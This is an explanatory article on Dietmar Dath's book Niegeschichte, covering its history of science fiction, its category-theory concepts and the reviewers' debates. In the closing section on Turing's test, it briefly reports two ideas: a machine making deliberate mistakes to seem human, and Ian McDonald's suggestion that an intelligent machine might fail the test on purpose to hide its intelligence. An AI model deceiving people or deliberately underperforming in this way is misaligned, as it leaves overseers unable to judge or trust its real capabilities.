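# Dietmar Dath's Niegeschichte (2019): science fiction as an art and thinking machine

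## What is Niegeschichte, and what history of science fiction does it tell?

*Niegeschichte: Science Fiction als Kunst- und Denkmaschine* ("Never-history: science fiction as a machine for art and thought") is a study of science fiction (SF) by the German novelist and critic Dietmar Dath, published by Matthes & Seitz in Berlin in 2019. Dath follows SF through books, film, television, comics and music from the nineteenth century to the present, and argues that the genre is both an art and a way of finding things out.

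Dath, born in Rheinfelden, Germany, in 1970, studied physics and literature at the University of Freiburg. He has worked as a journalist since 1990 and became chief editor of the music magazine *Spex* in 1998. In 2001 he moved to the arts pages of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, one of Germany's leading newspapers, where he later became film editor. His first novel appeared in 1995. Two later ones, *Die Abschaffung der Arten* ("The Abolition of Species") and *Pulsarnacht* ("Pulsar Night"), won the Kurd-Laßwitz-Preis, a German SF award. He is a Marxist who wants to abolish private property. In *Dietmar Dath*, an entry in a lexicon of contemporary German-language literature, Björn Vedder describes novels that move freely between theory and fiction and in which Dath appears as a character. In *Niegeschichte* (2020), a review written for German physicists in Physik Journal, Alexander Pawlak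 found that Dath's study mixes fiction, autobiography and theory just as freely.

The book is very long. The bibliographic record in Author Wars' *Niegeschichte* lists seven pages of contents, a main text that ends on page 877, thirty pages of notes, ten of bibliography, an index of persons, and a subject index that runs to page 942. In *Ein Quantensprung für die Erzähltheorie* ("A quantum leap for narrative theory"), the most enthusiastic of the reviews, Hannes Fricke (2025) calls the two indexes a luxury that few publishers still allow. In *Rezension*, a much cooler review, Johanna Lenhart (2022) objects that the references are too thin for readers to follow up, and that Dath sometimes invokes "the secondary literature" without naming any of it. The bibliography supports her criticism, since it has only ten pages for more than 850 pages of text.

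### The title and the subtitle

The German word *Geschichte* means both "story" and "history", so *Niegeschichte* means both "never-story" and "never-history". Dath uses it for the whole body of stories that SF tells. In a passage that Lenhart quotes, Dath proposes looking at all of SF as if it were complete, including works that nobody has yet written, filmed or drawn. Fricke explains the "never" by saying that whatever people make up about the future will not come true. For Fricke, making it up is useful as a way to try out thoughts, which can take away some fear of what is coming and help people understand the present. The publisher, Matthes & Seitz Berlin, similarly argues on its English-language page, *Never Story*, that SF matters to the future precisely because it tells of what will never happen.

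Dath says that the subtitle states two findings (p. 21, quoted in Fricke): people can enjoy SF as art, and it helps them think about things and relations that would otherwise have to stay unthought. One good SF novel would be enough to establish the first claim. The second is far stronger, because it would fail wherever an essay, a proof or an experiment could have led to the same idea.

But in another passage that Lenhart quotes, Dath calls the subtitle's pair a hendiadys, a figure of speech in which two words joined by "and" express a single idea. He writes there that SF is distinctive because it "finds something out by depicting something". He also turns the genre's name into a thesis: "Fiction is a special sort of science." His history therefore examines how the stories work, and how writers, editors or film-makers changed this at each stage, rather than surveying themes such as robots,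 aliens or time travel.

### From Verne to the American magazines

After an opening chapter, "Voraussetzungen und Fragen" ("Presuppositions and questions"), the history begins with a "Vorgeschichte der Niegeschichte" ("Prehistory of never-history"). Matthes & Seitz Berlin names Mary Shelley as a starting point and calls the whole history a "story of conquest". The reviewers agree that Jules Verne and H. G. Wells dominate the prehistory chapter as the main sources of ideas for what was not yet a distinct genre.

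Reviewers report Dath's defence of Verne more fully than any other judgement in this chapter. Verne fills page after page with scientific facts, and many translators have cut these passages heavily, so many of his readers have hardly seen them. Readers today call such a passage an "info dump", usually as a complaint. Simon Spiegel reports in *Wenn Theorie zu Science Fiction wird* ("When theory becomes science fiction") that Dath treats these passages as a style, comparable to the formal experiments of James Joyce, the poet Gottfried Benn or the novelist Arno Schmidt. Dath writes on page 137 that SF turns knowledge "as knowledge" into poetry, "whether real or invented". If an invented fact can serve the same artistic purpose as a real one, then Verne's accuracy is irrelevant, and his legacy to later writers was a manner of writing.

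Spiegel, an SF scholar with little patience for most of the book's theory, thinks the comparison with Joyce is overdone but accepts the main point. He adds that the American novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, whom Dath does not seem to value much, has long defended the info dump on the same grounds. He leaves open whether Verne handles facts as well as Robinson does.

The third chapter turns to the United States, where pulp magazines devoted to the genre appeared from the 1920s. It focuses on two editors, Hugo Gernsback of *Amazing Stories* and John W. Campbell of *Astounding Science Fiction*. By Lenhart's account, Dath presents them as gatekeepers whose committed selection gave SF a sharper profile. Unlike Verne and Wells, whose books people later called science fiction, writers for Gernsback and Campbell had to satisfy an editor who had already decided what the genre was. Spiegel mentions with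 some amusement that Dath tries to raise Gernsback's standing much as he raises Verne's.

The title of the fourth chapter, "Innovation als Expansion" ("Innovation as expansion"), sums up its thesis that SF renewed itself by growing. The chapter covers the period that Lenhart calls the genre's classical age. It centres on Robert A. Heinlein and Isaac Asimov, the author of the robot stories, but also looks beyond Anglo-American SF, with excursions to Arthur C. Clarke and the Soviet writer Ivan Yefremov. None of the reviewers quotes a verdict on any of the four. Fricke quotes a general remark that suits a period of expansion, from page 282, between the pages on Verne and those on the 1960s. Dath says there that SF need not worry whether it hits or misses the world, because for SF "the world" is something to be built. Its prose is a blueprint from which the reader's mind builds something new,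 whereas realist prose gives a likeness of what that mind already knows.

### The New Wave and Joanna Russ

The New Wave was a movement of the 1960s and 1970s whose writers wanted SF to be more experimental and more literary. Lenhart names J. G. Ballard, Samuel R. Delany and Octavia Butler among Dath's examples and summarizes Dath's view that they renewed the genre from inside by playing with its conventions. They worked on the habits that readers had formed while expansion was adding new territory to SF.

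Dath follows this change well beyond genre science fiction. On page 403 he says that Franz Kafka transformed language by diligently mistaking the world for its vaguest and often comic possibilities, rather than recording his own "Kafkaesque" moods. Pawlak notes in Physik Journal that Dath reads the late work of the American novelist Philip K. Dick alongside the systems theory of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In a passage from page 414 that Fricke quotes, Dath says that he has visited Dick and the film directors Stanley Kubrick and Andrei Tarkovsky, and left them behind, to arrive at last at the singer David Bowie. Bowie's "Starman" comes, in Dath's phrase, from an outer space that has collapsed into inner space. Dath thus has a singer complete a movement that began among novelists, which is typical of how he writes history. Lenhart finds the choice of Bowie fitting but unsurprising.

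The American feminist writer Joanna Russ is one of only two authors with a chapter to themselves, and in hers, the sixth, Dath calls her simply "the best". Reviewers report this ranking but little of his argument for it. They also describe his anger at what German publishers did to her work. On page 455 he asks whether Thomas Ziegler's translations are "still innocent error or already forgery", and from page 717 he attacks two more translators under the heading "Missverstehen als Fehlübersetzen" ("Misunderstanding as mistranslation"). If he is right about Ziegler, German readers who found Russ unremarkable may have been judging the translation rather than her writing. Spiegel notes that Dath also treats Russ, Gwyneth Jones and Harlan Ellison as authorities on what SF is, and prefers these three writers to professors of literature.

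### Star Wars, Doctor Who and Greg Egan

The seventh chapter, "Zersplitterung und Neosynthesen" ("Fragmentation and new syntheses"), covers what happened when SF became a mass business on screen, and treats *Star Wars* as the disaster. In a passage quoted by Fricke (page 530), Dath describes how pop established itself worldwide as an Anglo-American invention, swallowed the novum, the new thing at the heart of the avant-garde, and spat it out again as a marketing tool. He criticizes the later blockbusters too, calling them "Transformers" pile-ups of giant scrap (page 192).

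Dath contrasts *Star Wars* with the British television series *Doctor Who*, which Lenhart lists as his positive example. Neither she nor anyone else gives his reasons. But since he praises a long-running family programme and makes room for comics, manga, anime and Bowie, he cannot be objecting to SF because it is popular or because it has left the printed page. The words about marketing suggest that he objects to selling works as new when they offer nothing new to think about. This is also a Marxist complaint about what the market does to art.

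Pawlak's outline in Physik Journal continues the history through cyberpunk, the computer-minded SF of the 1980s, to the Chinese novelist Cixin Liu. The publisher adds Benjanun Sriduangkaew as an example of recent work from outside Europe and North America. The last historical chapter is devoted to the Australian writer Greg Egan. He writes hard SF, which builds its stories on scientific and technical speculation, and many of his characters are minds running as software. In this chapter Dath casts the English critic and novelist Adam Roberts as the ignorant reader, who judges SF by entirely the wrong criteria. Spiegel is unimpressed by this, and thinks Roberts has written several intelligent books on the subject. Ending with Egan is consistent, because a reader who accepts that Verne's catalogues of facts are a style has already accepted the main thing needed to appreciate Egan's demanding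 fiction.

The book closes with two theoretical chapters. In them, Dath discusses Marx, the Marxist philosophers Georg Lukács, Mikhail Lifshitz and Louis Althusser, and the East German playwright Peter Hacks. He also returns to the terms he set out at the start, many of them borrowed from category theory, a branch of mathematics. On page 846, he attacks poststructuralism as structuralism turned wholly fatalistic, about as hard to believe and as easy to recount as the Catholic Trinity. On page 877, the last of the main text, he recommends SF as an antidote to Platonism "from revealed religion to political dogma" and writes that "where the real is not true, art can show it."

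### What the history leaves out

The chapters follow a conventional order, and Lenhart says that Dath mostly keeps to the usual history of the genre. His subjectivity shows in how much space he gives each writer. Lenhart is surprised that Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, among the best known in the genre, are almost entirely missing. Pawlak, in *Physik Journal*, misses Dick's early work and observes how long Dath spends on Ellison, Russ and Egan, the writers who formed him. Lenhart also mentions anecdotes from Dath's childhood and youth. In a review for the yearbook *Das Science Fiction Jahr*, quoted by *Spiegel*, Kai U. Jürgens called the result "radically subjective" and under no obligation to be balanced.

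Personal taste explains most of these gaps, but Dath excludes slipstream on principle. Slipstream is fiction that borrows elements of SF or fantasy without belonging to either genre. Dath dismisses it because he thinks its authors use those elements only as "rhetorical gestures of estrangement and exaggeration". The distinction is real for someone who thinks that SF is a way of finding things out, because a talking machine used as a figure of speech has no consequences to work out. Lenhart sees the exclusion as a narrow-minded fantasy of purity. Her objection has some force, since Dath includes Kafka and Bowie in his history.

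### The quarrel over science fiction's reputation

Dath complains that critics and literary scholars hold SF in low esteem, and Fricke agrees. In October 2007 Marcel Reich-Ranicki, then the most famous literary critic in Germany, wrote in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, where Dath had worked on the arts pages since 2001, that it was no accident that critics paid SF so little attention. The undoubted merits of this prose, he wrote, "have nothing to do with art". Fricke denies that times have changed. He finds it absurd to imagine the German SF author Wolfgang Jeschke, whom he considers a badly underrated stylist, appearing in Michael Maar's celebrated recent study of literary style.

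Lenhart replies that the complaint is a commonplace. She also offers evidence against it: slipstream is a favourite subject of the arts pages and of academics. Spiegel mentions some fifty years of scholarship on SF with its own technical vocabulary. Dath knows that scholarship but keeps his distance from it. On page 21 he writes that most of what the "academic and crypto-academic tribes" believe they have found in SF is remote from his purposes, and he names Fredric Jameson, Darko Suvin and Delany. His own career also counts against the complaint. The literary publisher Suhrkamp published *Die Abschaffung der Arten*, his SF novel about a civilisation of genetically altered animals, in 2008, a year after Reich-Ranicki's verdict. According to Vedder, it brought him wider attention than his earlier books.

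A narrower version of the complaint still holds. German critics have been readier to welcome SF when a literary imprint publishes it, or when other writers borrow it as a device, than when it comes from the genre's own writers. One critic's column and one author's absence from a book on style are weak evidence for a broader claim.

### Three books in one volume

Spiegel sees at least three books in Niegeschichte: a theory of SF, a history of SF literature, and a set of long portraits of authors who matter to Dath. He reviews only the theory, and most of his harsh judgements apply to that part alone. Lenhart wonders whether the book is meant to be a monograph, a reading diary or a commentary on Marx. She is sure only that it is not the "introduction" that the publisher's blurb promises.

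Pawlak says much the same in *Physik Journal*, though in a friendlier tone. The book isn't meant as an encyclopaedic history or a systematic introduction to theory, and he recommends it first of all to people who already value Dath as a novelist, because it contains so much background to his fiction. He says other readers need a strong interest in SF and its history, an open mind, tolerance for Dath's politics and patience with his sometimes monstrous sentences. Pawlak enjoyed the friction, and notes that Dath also insults *Physik Journal* itself.

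## How does science fiction work, according to Dath's theory?

Dath calls his method "functorial literary analysis". It describes how stories change what readers expect and takes most of its terms from category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. It has three main concepts. The suspension functor explains how readers come to accept an impossible world, and negative induction explains how a writer builds one. The tau-zero standpoint is the perspective the finished world offers.

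### The suspension functor

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Two arrows that meet end to end combine into one, and every object has an arrow to itself that changes nothing. In one standard example, the objects are topological spaces, such as a sphere or the surface of a doughnut. A topological space is a set of points with a structure that determines, roughly, which points lie near which. The arrows are the continuous maps, which do not tear a space apart. In another, the objects are groups, which are sets with an operation such as addition, and the arrows are the maps that respect the operation.

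Dath defines a functor on page 72 as a mapping between categories. It sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and preserves the way arrows combine. A forgetful functor drops structure. It turns a sphere into a bare set of points, from which nobody could tell whether the original was a sphere or a doughnut. A free functor works in the other direction and adds structure to a bare set, but only as much as the definition requires. To make a group from a set with the single element *a*, it adds *a* + *a*, *a* + *a* + *a* and so on, along with zero and all the negatives, which gives the integers.

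On page 73, in a passage that Spiegel quotes at length, Dath posits one category of expectations that come from experience of the world and another of expectations that fit SF. The suspension functor (*Aufhebungsfunktor*) turns the first into the second. It passes through a forgetful functor, which suspends what readers know from daily life and science, and then assigns a new structure as a free functor does. Dath's example is Samuel Taylor Coleridge's ballad "The Rime of the Ancient Mariner", in which a sailor shoots an albatross and brings a curse on his ship. Enlightened readers know that there are no enchanted seabirds. While they read, Dath says, they "forget" their expectations about the laws of nature, and the logic of the curse gives them new ones, so the events of the poem do not look like chaos.

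Coleridge also coined the phrase "willing suspension of disbelief". The German for this suspension is *Aufhebung*, a famous word in German philosophy. Hegel remarks in the *Science of Logic*, in a passage reprinted in the entry *Aufhebung* on nLab, an online reference work on category theory, that *aufheben* means both to preserve something and to put an end to it. The word can also mean to lift up. Something cancelled in this way, Hegel says, has lost its immediacy but has not become nothing. Dath refers to Hegel constantly, and the name of his functor suggests that readers keep their ordinary expectations even after setting them aside.

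Dath writes that he named his functor "in analogy" to a kind that occurs in category theory, and Pawlak, in Physik Journal, also calls Dath's borrowings from mathematics and physics analogies. A functor needs two categories, but in the passages that reviewers quote, Dath never specifies the objects and arrows of a category of expectations. One could take situations as the objects, and as the arrows the inferences that readers are ready to draw from one situation to another. In everyday life, an arrow leads from a sailor's death to his lying still. A functor must map every arrow to another arrow, but in the poem the dead crew get up and work the ropes, so this one has no counterpart there. Dath therefore has a good reason to route his functor through forgetting.

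But the comparison fails in two places. Dath says that the forgetful functor leaves only an unstructured heap of points, whereas readers of the poem still expect sailors without water to be thirsty. A free functor also leaves no room for choice, because the bare set determines the result, whereas Coleridge could have chosen another curse, or none. Unlike Coleridge's phrase, the mathematical comparison does suggest that expectations are connected and change together, although nobody can calculate with it.

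The American mathematician F. William Lawvere used the same German word, *Aufhebung*, in a much stricter sense. As nLab explains, he began with how one structure can hold together two opposed parts. For example, the even and the odd numbers are each a copy of all the natural numbers, made by doubling a number or by doubling it and adding one, and halving and rounding down undoes both. Lawvere then defined the *Aufhebung* of one level of a mathematical universe as the lowest level that resolves its opposites. Some levels have none, so a mathematician has to prove that it exists, while Dath's functor requires no such proof.

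Spiegel objects, on non-mathematical grounds, that readers don't forget anything. When he reads Gustave Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*, he always knows that he is reading a novel, and when he reads Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed*, he also knows that its planet Anarres does not exist. He overlooks this knowingly and willingly, as Coleridge's word "willing" implies. He sees no reason why Le Guin should require more forgetting than Flaubert, or a different kind. He seems right about reading, but his objection is stronger against the forgetful functor than against *Aufhebung*, because Hegel's term covers knowledge that a reader sets aside but still keeps.

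Dath also distinguishes the fantastic from realist fiction in a second way. On page 74 he compares the fantastic to a signal that closes a stretch of railway. Readers are not supposed to check the story, even if they could, because their experience is declared "not competent". Realist fiction, he says on page 728, comes with the promise that readers could check it with the means they already have, though hardly anyone would travel to Danzig to understand Günter Grass. Spiegel thinks that Dath is attacking a straw man. Walking around the Alexanderplatz in Berlin does not verify Alfred Döblin's novel *Berlin Alexanderplatz*, and scholars have long agreed that realism is a matter of changing conventions.

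Spiegel then gives an example that partly supports Dath. A novel set in present-day New York with green taxis wouldn't convince readers, and neither would a space opera whose astronaut goes for a spacewalk without a suit. He takes this to show that both kinds of fiction need to seem authentic and differ only in how they manage it. But a reader who knows New York can tell that the taxis are wrong, which no reader could do with the taxis of Anarres. Dath's closed railway line describes that difference fairly well, though the difference doesn't exactly match the boundary between genres, because readers' knowledge still applies to the astronaut in the SF story.

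### Negative induction

The suspension functor does not distinguish SF from ghost stories, as the example from Coleridge shows. Dath uses it to describe the fantastic in general, which he defines on page 74 as a set of techniques for suspending disbelief in counterintuitive or irrational things. He distinguishes SF from other kinds of the fantastic by what its writers do once disbelief is suspended.

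Induction is reasoning from particular cases to a general law. Dath reverses it and calls the result *Neginduktion*, or negative induction. On page 79 he describes it as deriving chains of events from laws that one "can choose almost at will, but must then obey". The events must be tellable as a story, and each must follow from earlier ones within the chosen laws. Logicians would call this deduction, though the freedom to choose the laws is unusual.

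Poul Anderson's novel *Tau Zero* (1970), which gave Dath the name for his third concept, fits this description closely, although no reviewer reports that Dath uses it to illustrate negative induction. Anderson starts from a real law. According to special relativity, less time passes aboard a fast ship than outside it, by the factor

tau = √(1 − v²/c²),

where *v* is the speed of the ship and *c* the speed of light. At 99% of the speed of light, tau is about 0.14, and one year on board corresponds to about seven years outside. At 99.99%, tau is about 0.014, and one year on board corresponds to about 71. Every two further nines multiply the figure by ten. Tau can come as near to zero as anyone likes, but no ship can reach zero.

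Anderson adds an invented engine that collects hydrogen from space for fuel, so the ship can keep accelerating. Then an accident destroys the ship's ability to brake. The crew cannot repair the damage where they are, because they would have to switch off the fields that protect them from oncoming gas. They need emptier space, far outside the galaxy. To get there within their lifetimes, they must fly faster, which lowers tau and makes even more time pass outside. With tau at one billionth, ten years on board correspond to ten billion years in the rest of the universe. The crew eventually outlive the universe, which in the novel collapses and begins again.

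Once the rules are set, the plot follows from them with very little further invention. The last step also shows how much freedom "almost at will" allows. The formula for tau does not determine whether the universe will collapse or whether a ship could survive the collapse, so Anderson chose those rules too, and then followed them.

Spiegel asks why anyone needs the new word when "extrapolation" is already common. The two are not quite the same, since extrapolating means continuing a known line, and Dath allows laws that nobody has ever observed. Lenhart finds a better equivalent in a passage by the American writer Harlan Ellison that Dath quotes in his book. Ellison calls the game of "what if" the core of the story and adds that "it must be internally consistent." He relates this to the suspension of disbelief, arguing that a fantastic story needs a stricter logic than an ordinary one because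 its author asks the audience to enter a landscape that has never existed. Ellison thus connects Dath's first two concepts.

A harder problem is that negative induction does not single out SF. Spiegel points to J. R. R. Tolkien and his successors, who build their worlds as consistently as any SF writer. Dath defines fantasy by its images and motifs, which come from myths, fairy tales and sagas. Spiegel accepts this, but notes that it describes where fantasy gets its material, while negative induction describes a method. A writer can easily combine the two, as Tolkien did. Spiegel proposes comparing the genres on the same basis. In his view, SF differs from fantasy in how it looks and sounds. It borrows from people's ideas of machines and scientific procedures, and so suggests that its world continues the real one. By that test, H. G. Wells's Martians and the time-travelling car in *Back to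 the Future* are both SF, even if the science is bad.

The definition also excludes too much. Plenty of SF ignores its own rules when the plot requires it, and Spiegel asks whether Dath would call such a story bad SF or not SF at all. Dath gives no answer. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem demanded the same rigour in *Phantastik und Futurologie*, a two-volume study that Dath never discusses, and Spiegel sees the same problem there. Negative induction works better as a standard of quality than as a definition, and it explains many of Dath's preferences, including his dislike of slipstream.

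The critic Darko Suvin introduced the word "novum" for the new thing that separates an SF world from the reader's, and most scholars of SF have adopted it. Dath mentions the term several times, each time adding that he prefers "nucleus". On page 122, in a passage quoted by Fricke, he writes that SF designs its ideas around a crystal of an idea, usually counterintuitive and always beyond the audience's power to check. He concludes that even a clumsily written SF story is more of a poetic construction than any realist text, and in that sense a poem. Dath may prefer "nucleus" because "novum" means only something new, while other things form around a nucleus or a crystal. That would fit his theory that the whole story grows out of a few chosen laws. But Suvin expected much the same of a novum, since he required it to dominate the narrative.

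### The tau-zero standpoint

A writer who can choose the laws of a world can also choose who observes it. Dath calls a point of view a "tau-zero standpoint" if the audience cannot reach it by experience but the writer presents it as one the story can convey. Spiegel gives the example of an intelligent tomato. An SF writer can assert that such a tomato exists and that readers can share its thoughts and feelings. The name is apt because nothing with mass can travel at tau zero, yet Anderson takes his readers closer and closer to it.

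Lenhart quotes Dath's simplest reason for thinking such standpoints inaccessible, which is that no human being can know what it is like not to be human. But Dath says on page 729 that the standpoint need not be non-human. It is enough to combine one human experience with another so that the result is "reliably inaccessible" to a given audience's actual experience. Fricke suggests the example of two brains mapped onto each other until two people become one. Dath writes on page 730 that SF shows familiar things differently from such a position, with knowledge that is new but invented.

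Neither critic thinks this is unique to SF. Spiegel points out that he cannot know what it is like to be Effi Briest either. In Theodor Fontane's 1895 novel, she is a young Prussian woman whose parents marry her to a much older man. Fontane gives the impression that such a woman might think and feel this way, just as an SF writer does for a being in some indefinite future, and readers cannot verify either impression.

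Dath cannot easily reply that women like Effi existed and some left letters, while no intelligent tomato has left anything. On page 729 he measures inaccessibility by the experience of a particular audience, and no reader today has been, or ever will be, a Prussian bride of the 1890s. By that measure, every historical novel would have a tau-zero standpoint, and so would many realist novels about distant lives. Dath could reserve the concept for SF by requiring a standpoint that nobody has ever occupied, but he would then have to give up his claim that a mixture of two ordinary human experiences is enough, at least where somebody has had both.

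Dath is more convincing when he uses an idea borrowed from other writers on SF, the "conceptual breakthrough", which is the moment in a story when its whole world appears in a new light. The Australian critic Peter Nicholls coined the term, though Dath credits Nicholls's colleague John Clute. At the end of the film *Planet of the Apes* (1968), an astronaut finds the remains of the Statue of Liberty on a beach, and the audience realises that the planet is Earth. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Conceptual Breakthrough* entry gives the example of James Blish's story "Surface Tension", whose hero breaks out of his tiny underwater world and finds a much larger one above his puddle. Blish thought that the shift from one paradigm to another was the essence of SF.

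Spiegel connects conceptual breakthrough with the tau-zero standpoint. An ordinary plot twist changes what readers think has happened, while a conceptual breakthrough changes the world in which it happened. The breakthrough can work only if the audience has already accepted the strange point of view. That standpoint can then change how readers see the familiar world as well. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction makes a similar connection in its entry on the novum, where the breakthrough comes when the new thing turns out to offer a new way of understanding the world.

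*Planet of the Apes* is also good evidence against the idea that SF makes people forget. The final scene would mean nothing to viewers who had forgotten the Earth and its monuments. They have to set that knowledge aside for most of the film but still have it ready when the statue appears. Hegel used *Aufhebung* to mean this combination of setting aside and keeping, so the name of Dath's functor describes what happens better than his explanation does.

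### The dispute over Dath's terms

Besides the suspension functor, Dath uses hom-functors, inclusion functors, truth functors, contravariant functors and Barcan formulas from modal logic. Spiegel accepts technical terms, including those borrowed from other fields, when they prevent misunderstandings, as when two doctors say "proximal femoral fracture" instead of "broken leg". But he thinks Dath's terms make communication harder. After a long struggle with the definition of the fantastic on page 74, Spiegel concludes that it differs little from the everyday one, in which the fantastic deals with things that are impossible as far as anyone now knows. Lenhart likewise finds that qualifications and references smother Dath's more original thoughts.

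Spiegel sometimes reads Dath unfairly. On page 735 Dath defines the tau-zero standpoint as "the positive" implicit in a negative, and explains in a long insertion that the negative is SF's own way of negating realist storytelling. Spiegel deletes the insertion and then complains that the remainder is meaningless. The full sentence is ugly but intelligible. It means that an SF writer who rejects the realist's point of view thereby adopts another, the tau-zero standpoint.

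The complaint is stronger where good terms already existed. Apart from a few general swipes, Dath does not explain where Suvin, Jameson and Delany went wrong. Spiegel, who is also very critical of Suvin and Jameson, would have liked an explanation. He is all the more puzzled because Suvin, like Dath, is a Marxist. Suvin's idea of "cognitive estrangement", SF's power to make the familiar world strange and so open to thought, also comes close to Dath's own view. Even the reading "protocols" Dath mentions come from Delany.

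Dath had already used category theory in his novel *Der Schnitt durch die Sonne* ("The Cut through the Sun"), where it serves as a universal tool for moving between layers of reality. In *A Novel about Category Theory*, a reader's review, Wopperer complained of overly theoretical introductions and silly practical applications. Pawlak, who is more patient, recalls in Physik Journal that the French writer Boris Vian compared the arrival of SF in literature to that of imaginary numbers in mathematics, and called both poetic operations. He also borrows Kurt Tucholsky's joke that James Joyce's *Ulysses* is like meat extract, which nobody can eat but which will go into many soups.

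Only Fricke defends the mathematics as mathematics. He calls its application to the theory of fiction a quantum leap. He argues that ordinary fiction relies on a world that exists, so readers can always feel a little at home in it. SF removes this support and follows its own laws, which makes it the extreme case, a "fiction of fiction". Category theory suits SF because categories consist essentially of maps, so a functor is a map between maps. Fricke also defends the difficulty, citing Goethe's anecdote about Timon, who wanted his children taught what they would never understand.

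Fricke's account gives little reason to trust that the central concept is precise. He twice prints *Aufhebungsfaktor* ("suspension factor") for *Aufhebungsfunktor*, which may just be a slip. But he also describes the concept only as a forgetful functor, omitting the free functor that is supposed to put the new expectations in place. He gives no example of a story about which the mathematics reveals something that Coleridge's and Ellison's plain words would have missed. He doubts that narrative theorists will notice Dath's challenge, and without such an example they have little reason to take it up.

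## What does Dath make of robots, computers and artificial minds in science fiction?

In the passages reviewers quote from *Niegeschichte*, the only machine Dath credits with thought is SF itself. On page 42 he writes that the genre does something no other genre does in this form: "It thinks." Spiegel, who quotes the line, calls it nonsense if taken literally, because a genre does not act. A more generous reading is that stories help readers think, much as pencil and paper help with long division.

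The reviewers say almost nothing about the machines in the stories. One chapter centres on Asimov and another covers only Egan, but no reviewer quotes Dath on Asimov's robots or Egan's software minds. Pawlak, in Physik Journal, mentions Dick's late work but not his androids. This is probably partly because Dath, as Lenhart notes, analyses how SF works rather than its motifs.

The critics give two examples of strange minds. Fricke mentions a pair of merged brains but doesn't make clear whether the example is Dath's. Spiegel's own example is GOLEM, the supercomputer that narrates Lem's *Also sprach GOLEM* (1981). He thinks readers can check the portrayal of GOLEM no better than that of Effi Briest. But he doesn't consider that engineers could open up a real supercomputer and examine its workings, a possibility that Dath takes up in a later essay.

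### A robot caught between two laws

*I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950) collects Asimov's early robot stories, including "Runaround", first published in Campbell's *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1942. No reviewer mentions it as one of Dath's examples, but it clearly shows what negative induction, Dath's term for choosing laws and then obeying them, can mean in a story about a machine.

Asimov's robots must follow three laws. A robot must not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two laws. In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury need selenium to repair the equipment that shields their station from the sun. One of them sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool. Hours later they find Speedy running in circles around the pool and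 babbling lines from Gilbert and Sullivan.

The engineers work out why. The order was casual, so it had little force. Speedy was also an expensive model, and the manufacturer had strengthened his Third Law to protect the investment. Near the pool, volcanic gases threaten to corrode him. Let *S* be the force of the order and *P*(*d*) the force of self-protection at a distance *d* from the pool. *S* is the same everywhere, while *P* grows as Speedy gets closer. Far from the pool, *S* is greater and he advances. Close to it, *P* is greater and he retreats. At the distance where

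*P*(*d*) = *S*

the two forces cancel out. All the points at that distance form a circle, and Speedy stays on it, because any step inwards drives him out again and any step outwards draws him back.

The same reasoning applies to the rescue attempts. The engineers first release more of the harmful gas, hoping to drive Speedy home. This raises *P*, but he only retreats until the forces balance again. Then one of the engineers walks out into heat that will kill him unless Speedy comes to his aid. The First Law outweighs both other forces, and the robot breaks out of his circle.

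Asimov arguably cheats slightly by letting each law vary in strength, a rule he adds after stating the first three. If the Second Law simply outranked the Third, Speedy would go straight to the pool and take the damage instead of circling it. Dath's definition permits the added rule, and Asimov keeps to it afterwards.

"Runaround" shows Speedy's trouble from the outside, through two human engineers. Greg Egan's story "Learning to Be Me" (1990) comes much closer to Dath's tau-zero standpoint. Its characters carry a small computer in their skulls, the "jewel", which learns to imitate the brain so that it can one day replace it. A device called the teacher corrects the jewel whenever it differs from the brain. One day the narrator finds that he no longer controls his body. He concludes that he is the jewel, and that the teacher has stopped working. Readers then realise that they have been sharing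 a machine's point of view. Reviewers don't say whether Dath discusses this story either, but it helps explain why someone with his theory would give Egan a whole chapter.

### Turing's game as science fiction

Five years after the book, Dath wrote much more directly about artificial minds in his essay "Es schreibt und spricht. Hat's ein Gesicht?" ("It writes and speaks. Does it have a face?"). It appeared in *Das Science Fiction Jahr 2024* (Wylutzki and Kettlitz, 2024), a German yearbook whose main subject that year was artificial intelligence (AI). The essay's subtitle describes language, text and thought as a "triangle of problems" in SF.

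*Niegeschichte* discusses the imitation game, which the English mathematician Alan Turing devised in 1950. Dath says Turing wanted to make the question "Can machines think?" precise enough to answer for actual machines. In the game, a person exchanges messages with a hidden partner. If the partner is a machine and the person cannot tell, people may say that the machine thinks. Dath calls this idea pure SF and says nobody could turn the problem into a story more compactly.

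Dath also draws out the most awkward implication of Turing's test, that whoever lies as well as people do must think like them in other ways too. Turing's paper supports him. In a sample exchange, the hidden partner is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, pauses for half a minute and gives 105,621, which is a hundred too low. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. The step from lying to thinking has some basis, since a good liar has to keep track of what the other person believes. But a programmer could also build in the mistakes beforehand, in which case the programmer would be the one lying.

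Dath says that SF writers took up Turing's idea eagerly, though some did so to destroy it from within. He mentions Philip K. Dick's androids without going into detail. In Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), bounty hunters don't trust conversation alone, so they measure a suspect's blushing and eye movements during questioning. Even this test might mistake some mentally ill people for androids.

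Dath's other example is the British novelist Ian McDonald's remark that any machine smart enough to pass Turing's test would also be smart enough to fail it, and might prefer to hide its intelligence. Dath calls the remark as clever as it is wicked, and concludes that the test is basically worthless. McDonald's remark alone implies only that a failure proves nothing, while a pass could still count as evidence. Dath's separate argument against trusting a pass is that people have always projected life and even humanity onto the things around them, so a machine may convince them without having a mind.

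Experiments have since confirmed that machines can pass as human and that judges often misjudge them. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and a program at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a persona. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns users' statements into questions, fooled them 23% of the time.

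### The program that resists revision

Dath frames his discussion of Turing with a scene from *Welcome to Boy.net* (April 2024), an SF novel by the American writer Lyda Morehouse about two bounty hunters who love each other. In a restaurant, a serving machine called Margie grumbles that waiting tables is a waste of a brain the size of a planet. Hawk, one of the bounty hunters, recognises the joke from Marvin, the depressed robot in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. She briefly wonders whether Margie is claiming to be conscious, then dismisses the thought. The most advanced machines of her time are partly autonomous dolls, popular mostly for sex, which fake emotions well enough for most people.

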